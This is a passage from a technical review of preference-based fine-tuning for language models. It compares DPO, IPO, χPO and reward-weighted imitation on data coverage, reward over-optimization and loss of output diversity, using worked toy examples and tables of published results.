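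Offline IPO improved only slightly on its starting point even when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which won most of its comparisons. It did better when at least one response came from the starting model. The quality of preferred answers, which Pan and colleagues emphasize, may therefore help DPO-like losses only if the data also resemble the model's own output. Imitation should benefit more from high-quality data because its target changes with the data distribution, but this test covered only IPO.

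Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. As the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap with training on the original offline data narrowed more slowly.

### How fresh samples improve their own coverage

Kim and colleagues explain why repeated sampling can work without deliberate exploration. For example, if a first round of training on A, B and C generalizes only half as well as in the ideal case above (w = 0.5 instead of 1), D's probability rises from 1% to 5%, and four new draws include it 19% of the time instead of 4%. Once D appears, raters can compare it directly, so the next update is better informed.

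Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO with linear features and Bradley-Terry preferences. Let C measure how badly the starting policy covers the target, and let ε be the remaining error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, a learner that only has samples from the starting policy needs at least about C/ε² comparisons. DPO with fresh samples needs about C·log(1/ε), or a number of order 1/ε² if that is larger. Ignoring constants, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 give 100,000 comparisons without fresh samples and about 2,300 with them. Both methods need about C comparisons before they learn anything useful.

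The experimental results are consistent with the theory, although the fresh samples also had new labels from a reward model. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, and the table shows its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| DPO with fresh samples, one round | 39.8% |
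| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |

On summarization, offline DPO stopped improving after the first epoch and then got worse, while DPO with fresh samples kept improving over five rounds.

The theory also suggests a way to collect better fixed data. Kim and colleagues design a distribution of prompts and responses that covers every direction in the feature space, and draw half of each batch from it. They prove that two rounds are then enough and that the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. Developers could collect the designed half before training starts. However, the proof relies on known features, and nobody has a comparable list of features for the responses of a real language model.

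### Distilling preferences into offline training

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of the gap between offline and iterative DPO to a separate preference model rather than to coverage. Iterative DPO alternates between generating responses and training on them, and uses this model to label the new responses, whereas offline DPO has no such model.

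In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a separate preference model fitted to the same pairs predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO policy. The separate model adds only one output layer to turn a hidden vector into a score, while the policy's implied reward is a sum of log-probabilities computed over a whole vocabulary. That makes the policy more flexible and more likely to overfit. When the labels were randomly flipped, only the policy could memorize them.

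The offline method DP3O therefore fits a separate preference model to the fixed pairs and mixes its predicted probabilities, as soft labels, with the original labels. In the toy example, DPO trained on a single recorded win for C over A keeps widening the margin between them without limit. If the label is instead 88%, the true probability, the margin stops growing at 2 when β = 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the judge. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's preferred answers.

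| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The paper describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but DP3O closes only about half of the gap. Better labels for the recorded pairs may explain that half, but they cannot add a missing response. Even with perfect probabilities for every comparison among A, B and C, D's share of the probability would still depend on how the network generalizes.

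## Over-optimization

A model over-optimizes when its true quality falls while its training signal keeps improving. In RLHF the signal is a reward model's score, and training favours any new response the reward model rates too highly. Losses on fixed data avoid this because no reward model scores the model's new responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) therefore treats DPO's over-optimization as a separate problem, overfitting to the training data. In its experiments, PPO exploited the reward model so badly that PPO performed worse than DPO.

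DPO and weighted imitation can both over-optimize, but for different reasons. DPO can widen the margin between two responses without limit, while weighted imitation magnifies errors in the reward scores.

### A single unanimous comparison

Suppose a dataset contains one comparison, in which y_w beat y_l. DPO's loss is then log(1 + exp(−βm)), where m is the margin.

| Margin m | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
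|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever β is, and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, where y_l has zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins has an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, and no finite β can outweigh that difference.

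Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite and the KL penalty effective.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* proposes IPO as a remedy, using a squared loss with a finite target for the margin. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the paper's version of IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)). That is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum is 100% at any β. The paper also reports experiments that trained small policies on three responses, with each pair compared once. DPO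 put nearly all the probability on the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. DPO also pushed the probability of any response without a win towards zero. In a dataset of pairs, a rejected response often appears only once, so it has no wins.

β still matters in practice because training is finite. If gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adjusts only the margin, the margin after t steps is roughly log(β²t)/β once β²t is large. After 1,000 steps it is about 7 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1. After a million steps it is about 14 and 92. A larger β slows the growth but does not stop it.

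### Quality rises, then falls

The largest study of this problem on fixed data is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than those in the dataset.

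With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Most 6.9-billion-parameter models with a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, did best after about 25% of an epoch and then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The decline began before these models had seen every example once, so repeated passes over the data can't be the only cause.

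The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings and over-optimized almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC did, and the largest model over-optimized little or not at all with IPO. This result supports the argument for a finite target margin, although SLiC, whose loss also gives no benefit for widening the margin past a finite point, did about as badly as DPO.

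Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier work had found for RLHF,

R(d) = d·(α − γ·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

Here α and γ are fitted constants. (The paper writes β for γ, but this β is not the temperature.) The curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1). The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence, but a quadratic function of d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't favor this formula over the quadratic in d.

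Training statistics did not show when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy at picking the preferred response had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Tang and colleagues also found little correlation between how accurately offline policies classified pairs and how good their responses were. Their offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy on the training pairs, while the online policies stayed below about 50% but wrote better responses.

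Length explains part of the decline in quality. Smaller models, and models held close to the reference, relied more on length as a sign of quality. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

### Why small losses allow bad policies

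Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the flaw behind Song and colleagues' leaky policy, and they give an example in which that flaw exists even when raters disagree. In the example, one response beats another once and loses to it once, and a third never appears in the data. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the lowest possible DPO loss, and so does one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%.

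They also trained a small recurrent network to choose sequences of actions, using a single preference between two sequences. After SFT on the preferred sequence, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the data became less likely.

IPO's finite margin doesn't solve this problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far each probability can move from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when the data distribution and the reference policy can produce the same responses. They also give a three-response example where this condition fails and IPO has infinitely many optima.

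*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also attributes over-optimization to the regularization, which offline losses apply only to recorded responses. The paper proposes importance weights to correct for the difference between those responses and the current policy's. These weights can correct the proportions of recorded responses but can't supply missing ones, whereas the KL penalty in HyPO uses fresh samples.

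### Reward errors in the exponent

Weighted imitation has a finite optimum, in which each recorded response has a probability equal to its share of the weight. Training can't push a margin to infinity, but the weights themselves can be wrong. Suppose the reward model's score is r + e, where r is the true reward and e is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The weight becomes exp(r/β)·exp(e/β). The errors average zero, but the second factor does not average one. Its mean is

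E[exp(e/β)] = exp(s²/(2β²)).

Uncertainty therefore raises the average weight as much as adding s²/(2β) to the reward would. The table shows the effect for s = 1.

| β | Average weight multiplied by | Equivalent bonus in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 2 |

Exponential weights favour noisy scores for the same reason they favoured the gamble in Štrupl and colleagues' example. Most of the responses with uncertain scores gain nothing, because half the errors are negative. At β = 0.5, the 2.3% of responses with errors above two standard deviations receive half the total weight.

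If the reward model is equally uncertain about all responses, and its errors are unrelated to true quality, a low temperature still raises true quality on average, though by less than it raises the scores. Over-optimization becomes likely when the reward model is less reliable on worse responses. Suppose half of a large pool of responses are familiar, with a true reward of 1 and no scoring error. The other half are unfamiliar, with a true reward of 0 and errors with s = 1.

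| β | Weight on unfamiliar responses | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.95 | 0.02 |

As the temperature β falls, the estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near β = 1 and then collapses. These curves resemble those for DPO, but the collapse here comes from the choice of temperature rather than the length of training.

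The calculation assumes that all responses share one pool of weight, as they do across prompts when the weights are unnormalized. Normalizing within each prompt's list reduces the damage, because an overrated response can take weight only from other responses in its list. With one familiar and one unfamiliar response per prompt, the unfamiliar one scores higher only if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The average true reward is therefore 0.84 even at a temperature near zero. With eight responses of each kind, an unfamiliar one scores highest 75% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.25. Longer lists contain more good answers but also more chances for a large error. The log K limit on how far the target can move from the list also rises with list length.

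In weighted imitation, over-optimization is limited to overrated responses in the dataset. If the reward model would give a high score to a string of gibberish outside the dataset, RLHF may train the policy to produce it, but weighted imitation never scores it. At worst, weighted imitation's target is a policy that always gives the worst response in each list.

This limit applies to the training prompts. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, the network can learn to give long answers to new prompts as well. More data would average out random errors but not this kind of bias.

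### Clipping and early stopping

Clipping the weights reduces the influence of large errors. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, a cap of 20 on the factor exp(e/β) lowers the factor's average from 7.4 to 3.6. The 2.3% of responses with the largest errors then receive 13% of the weight instead of half. A cap on the whole weight, like AWR's, limits overrated and excellent responses alike, so it also removes weight differences that reflect real differences in quality.

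If developers can estimate s for each response, for example from the disagreement between several reward models, they can subtract s²/(2β) from the score. This cancels the average bonus for uncertainty without needing a cap. Subtracting more would make the method pessimistic, so it would treat uncertain responses as worse than their scores suggest.

Early stopping plays a different role in DPO than in weighted imitation. When labels are unanimous, it may be the only thing that keeps DPO's margin finite. The peak at 25% of an epoch suggests that developers should test several checkpoints within the first epoch. Since the training loss doesn't show the peak, they need people or a separate model to judge new responses.

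With weighted imitation, stopping early keeps the network closer to its starting point and limits memorization, but it doesn't correct errors in the example weights. If those errors make a bad response the target, each further training step moves the network towards it. Raising the temperature addresses the errors more directly.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimization on fixed data is partly caused by the algorithm, not only by a lack of information in the data. They show that a different penalty can do better with the same data.

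Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. What matters after training is its error on the new policy's responses. Define

C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average absolute error on the new policy's responses to √(C·ε²). C is large when the policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly limits how much harm reward errors can do.

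KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 5. The error adds only 0.000025 to ε², so it would barely show up in tests on the reference's responses. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 13.8. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.4, well below the false gain of 5. A chi-squared penalty for the same policy would be about 50,000.

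For rewards between 0 and R, training can make a response at most about exp(R/β) times more likely. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which this difference determines the outcome. The table uses their four responses, with β = 0.1 for both targets and n = 100, where n is also the number of comparisons. Both rare responses are missing from the data about 13% of the time, and the reward model may then confuse them.

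| Response | Reference | True reward | Estimated reward | Target with KL penalty | Target with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | | | 0.20 | 0.47 |

No method could learn from these data which rare response is good, but a method can learn that the common, decent response is better than the common, bad one. The target with both penalties uses this well. The KL target puts most of its probability on the rare, bad response and does worse than the reference. Raising β to 0.2 improves its true reward to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no single β lets DPO both avoid such errors and learn enough from the data.

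### Chi-squared preference optimization

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO uses β·log z as the reward, while χPO uses β·φ(z), where

φ(z) = z + log z.

The loss is then

L_χPO = −E[log σ(clip(β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l)))],

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty and the extra z from the chi-squared penalty. For φ(z) to reach 10, a response has to become only 7.9 times as likely as under the reference. For log z to reach 10, it has to become about 22,000 times as likely.

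χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the derivation of a DPO-like loss then fails. But the logarithm also means that the new function alone doesn't solve the problem of unanimous labels. As z_l approaches zero, φ(z_l) still goes to minus infinity, so the loss would keep falling without the clip. Once the difference exceeds 2R, the clip makes the gradient zero, and that pair stops affecting training.

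The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy. Leaving out constants, its true expected reward falls short of the other policy's by at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C now measures how well the reference covers the other policy, and ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A large β increases the middle term, which is the cost of staying near the reference. A small β increases the last term, which is the cost of trusting reward errors. With the best β, the shortfall is of order √(C/n), so χPO needs only single-policy coverage, while DPO's guarantee needs global coverage.

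The guarantee holds only if the reference policy generated the pairs, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the network can represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty. The constants grow as exp(2R), which is about 3,000 for a reward range R of 4. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know. They can choose β without knowing C, but the bound is then weaker. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't follow any reward model, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

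They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO does not give such a guarantee in general. Existing proofs for that combination assume that the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. Imitating the preferred answers kept refusals from falling in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't reliably prevent over-optimization.

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarization task that Rafailov and colleagues used. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

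| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO because its penalty is then stronger. The methods' best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, are within the margin of error of each other. χPO's advantage is that it degrades less when β is poorly chosen or training runs for too many epochs, although at β = 0.05 it also got worse by the fourth epoch. This matters when developers have no reliable judge for deciding when to stop training.

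The same idea could help weighted imitation. The target with both penalties weights each response by a function that grows exponentially for low rewards but almost linearly for high ones. With linear weights, positive and negative reward errors cancel on average, so uncertainty about a response's reward does not raise its average weight. However, linear weights favor responses that really are much better less strongly than exponential weights do.

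### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to plot quality against KL divergence for both graded weighted imitation and a contrastive loss on the same data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) plots this trade-off for contrastive losses only. Its method, ε-DPO, adjusts β separately for each pair. It lowers β if a slightly smaller value would separate the two responses more clearly, and raises it if a slightly larger one would. It estimates the effect from the token logits of the current and reference policies, so it doesn't need to train extra models.

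One experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpful and harmless dialogue at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. ε-DPO also beat TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training, at the same KL divergence. A fixed β therefore achieves a lower win rate than is possible at a given divergence, but the result doesn't show whether a contrastive loss achieves a higher win rate than weighted imitation at the same divergence.

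The plots by Tang and colleagues for IPO and an imitation loss come closest to this comparison, but they contrast online with offline training, and the imitation loss had no graded weights.

A direct test would need several scored responses per prompt and a separate judge of true quality. All models should start from one fine-tuned on every response with equal weights, as Tang and colleagues did. Otherwise, weighted imitation would move away from the reference just by learning the dataset's style, even if its weights contained no information about quality. Developers could then train weighted imitation, InfoNCA and DPO on the same responses, using the same weights for the first two. Because β affects each loss differently, they would need to try many values, save checkpoints from the first tenth of an epoch onwards, and compare the models at equal KL divergence.

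The experiment should also add known amounts of noise to the reward scores. If the analysis above is right, noise should hurt weighted imitation most at low temperatures and with long lists, and the harm should remain even if training stops early. DPO's decline should depend more on how long training runs and how many pairs have unanimous labels.

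## Loss of diversity

Training on rankings can make a model's answers more alike. This is a drawback in creative writing, on contested questions, and on hard problems where a model may need several different attempts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs.

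The usual explanation for the loss of diversity is that SFT minimizes forward KL, which is mode-covering, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast. If the direction of the KL were the main cause, weighted imitation would preserve diversity better than RLHF does.

### Measures of diversity

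Researchers use several measures, which often disagree:

- **Distinct-n** is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. It measures wording, not meaning, and long texts tend to score lower because they repeat common phrases. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this.
- **Embedding distance** is the average distance between vectors that represent the meanings of answers. The Vendi score converts the same vectors into an effective number of different answers.
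- **Entropy** measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and its exponential is an effective number of responses. Entropy treats two paraphrases as no more alike than two opposite answers, and it counts bad answers too.
- **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

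Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9% and the second's is 50%.

A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can still vary its answers across prompts and use a wide vocabulary overall.

### When the direction of KL matters

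Forward and reverse KL share the minimizer π*, so they preserve the same diversity unless the model can't represent π* or training stops early.

For example, suppose the target gives "green leaf" and "blue sky" 49.95% each, and "green sky" and "blue leaf" 0.05% each, but the model has to choose its two words independently. Under forward KL, its best policy gives each phrase 25%, which keeps both good phrases but makes half of the output nonsense. Under reverse KL, its best policy gives one of the two good phrases more than 99%. Li and colleagues show a similar contrast with small diffusion models, where their reverse-KL loss concentrates samples on the target's main peak.

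Early in training, forward KL also raises rare answers such as D faster than reverse KL does.

Reversing the penalty in the RLHF objective is a different change, because it alters the target itself. If the penalty is KL(π_ref‖π), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is

π(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the toy example at β = 1, this gives D 71% and an entropy of 0.90. The usual penalty gives D 21% and an entropy of 1.37. The same β isn't equally strong in both, but the usual penalty still does better at equal reward. At β = 0.6 it gives the same average reward as the reversed penalty, about 3.0, with an entropy of 1.02. So the supposedly mode-covering penalty leaves less variety here.

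Experiments comparing forward and reverse KL penalties have given mixed results. Reverse KL worked better on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Forward KL worked much better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). The reference there was an adjusted version of the current policy, and reverse KL made the policy imitate this imperfect reference too closely.

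### How narrow is the target?

The table shows the RLHF target for the toy example at several temperatures.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| β = 2 | 42% | 35% | 17% | 5% | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 31% | 25% | 21% | 1.37 | 4.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 13% | 79% | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.02 | 1.0 |

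As β falls, the entropy first rises, because reweighting moves probability from the common bad response to rarer, better ones. Once D has overtaken the others, lowering β further only concentrates probability on it. By the ratio condition derived earlier, D overtakes A at β = 0.98, C at 0.91 and B at 0.88, so the entropy peaks near β = 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested that condition by training a small policy with two high-reward regions. The condition predicted that the policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

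They conclude that the correct solution to the RLHF problem often loses diversity. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal responses about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If all correct answers have the same reward, they keep their relative proportions from the reference at any β, so a rare correct answer stays just as rare relative to a common one.

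*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. That guarantee is weak, because it holds even at β = 0.25 in the table, where three of the four responses have almost no probability.

### Target or divergence?

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence rather than the target distribution. Their target removes a model's incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. They train the model to match this target using α-divergences, which range from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

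Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested it on 200 others. Values of α near 1 gave high pass@1, while α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of all the methods they compared. GRPO, without a KL penalty, did much better than the untrained model on single attempts but worse by 16 attempts. Since the target stayed the same while α changed, the differences across α are good evidence that the choice of divergence matters in practice. They acknowledge they can't yet tell whether the cause is limited model capacity or the path that training takes.

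The two groups also have different standards of diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues consider it ideal to preserve the original proportions of correct answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be likely, including those that were rare.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the target explains only part of the loss of diversity. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The exact target would never make 2 more likely than 1, so it can't explain any run that settled on 2.

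*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two explanations. With rewards of 0 or 1, the reverse KL to the target is

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (success rate)/β + log Z.

Suppose a model can represent only two policies. One is 99% correct, gives varied answers and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. The other always gives the same correct answer and has a divergence of 7. Below β = 0.0017, the extra 1% of correct answers outweighs the difference in divergence, so reverse KL favours the single answer. The ideal target would be both correct and varied, but this model can't represent it.

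### Different causes in weighted imitation and DPO

Weighted imitation starts with the variety in the dataset, and sharp weights reduce it. A list with one copy of each toy response has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four responses. Weights at β = 1 lower this to 0.60, or 1.8 effective responses, compared with 4.0 for the RLHF target at the same β. Keeping only the top response leaves one per prompt, so any remaining variety has to come from generalization between prompts. If a few prompts hold most of the total weight, the model learns from a narrow range of topics and styles. Repeated rounds on fresh samples sharpen the policy further.

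DPO can reduce diversity even when both responses in a pair are good. If a rater has to choose between two equally good answers, DPO still trains the model to favor the chosen one, and when the pair has only a single label, widening the margin between them always lowers the loss. Weighted imitation would keep both answers if their rewards were equal.

DPO also amplifies majority preferences. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. At β = 1, DPO's target policy gives that answer 80% probability. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about a million to one. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference learning with a KL penalty can amplify dominant preferences.

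Raters may also like text that sounds typical. Suppose this taste adds a·log π_ref(y|x) to a reward q that measures quality. The target is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β)·exp(q(x,y)/β).

With a = 0.1, if one of two equally good answers were ten times as likely under the reference, raters would choose it only 56% of the time. But at β = 0.1, the target squares the reference probabilities, so the ratio of 10 becomes 100. Weighted imitation has this bias too if its reward model was trained on the same raters' choices.

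### A-LoL on helpful and harmless dialogue

Baheti and colleagues compared weighted imitation with contrastive losses on reward and diversity. Their dataset had 143,000 training conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and 8,200 test conversations. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained on this dataset and trained it further with 12 methods, using three random seeds for each.

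DPO and preference ranking optimization (PRO), which combines a ranking loss with SFT, used both responses in each pair. The other offline methods used only the preferred responses, and A-LoL filtered these further. PPO took almost six times as long as the offline methods. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training rewards, and a separate one with 6.5 billion scored the test answers.

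| Method | Test reward (± spread over seeds) | Length | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred responses | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.099 | 0.471 | 0.773 |
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.404 |
| SFT | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.084 | 0.336 | 0.552 |
| PRO | 54.1 ± 0.6 | 43.4 | 0.084 | 0.339 | 0.560 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 | 0.065 | 0.288 | 0.503 |
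| DPO without a reference | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 90.5 | 0.049 | 0.226 | 0.432 |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 | 0.091 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GOLD (reward times model probability) | 54.5 ± 0.3 | 44.2 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.584 |
| A-LoL with reward, not advantage | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.640 |
| A-LoL without importance weights | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 | 0.095 | 0.400 | 0.651 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 | 0.094 | 0.403 | 0.657 |
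| A-LoL, weights per token | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.105 | 0.464 | 0.727 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 | 0.090 | 0.387 | 0.639 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 | 0.123 | 0.381 | 0.546 |

DPO had the highest reward, but its reward varied more between seeds than A-LoL's. A-LoL's answers also had more varied wording, as measured by distinct-n. Part of this difference in wording comes from length, since distinct-n tends to fall as answers get longer and DPO's answers were over 50% longer than A-LoL's. PRO's answers were as long as SFT's and about as varied, so a contrastive loss does not always reduce distinct-n. Reward-weighted imitation gave more varied answers than SFT at almost the same length.

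PPO's answers were very short, which helps to explain its high distinct-1. It scored well on harmless answers but poorly on helpful ones.

Three people compared each answer from DPO and three versions of A-LoL with the dataset's preferred response. The table shows how often the models won and lost; the rest were ties or "neither".

| Method | Safer: won / lost | More helpful: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
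| DPO | 53.5% / 30.2% | 47.8% / 42.8% |
| A-LoL | 46.7% / 24.4% | 53.5% / 30.7% |
| A-LoL, weights per token | 63.3% / 14.3% | 49.3% / 38.1% |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty | 53.5% / 23.3% | 48.9% / 34.3% |

All three versions of A-LoL lost less often than DPO, but each safety figure is based on fewer than 50 comparisons, so most of these differences could be due to chance. A-LoL also did better than DPO when GPT-4 was the judge. The per-token version won 73% of safety comparisons and 55% of helpfulness comparisons, against 60% and 41% for DPO. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 judged PRO or PPO.

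Baheti and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so each model gave one fixed answer per prompt. They therefore measured variety across prompts, but not whether A-LoL would give different answers to the same prompt.

### Diversity after SFT and DPO

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much answers to the same prompt vary. Across 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a version after each training stage. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance.

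| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT minimizes forward KL, yet it caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that used it. Minimizing forward KL preserves the diversity of the training data, which may be much lower than the base model's. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT, then recovered some diversity by training on examples from more sources.

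DPO removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left to lose. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. DPO's effect on diversity therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the loss function.

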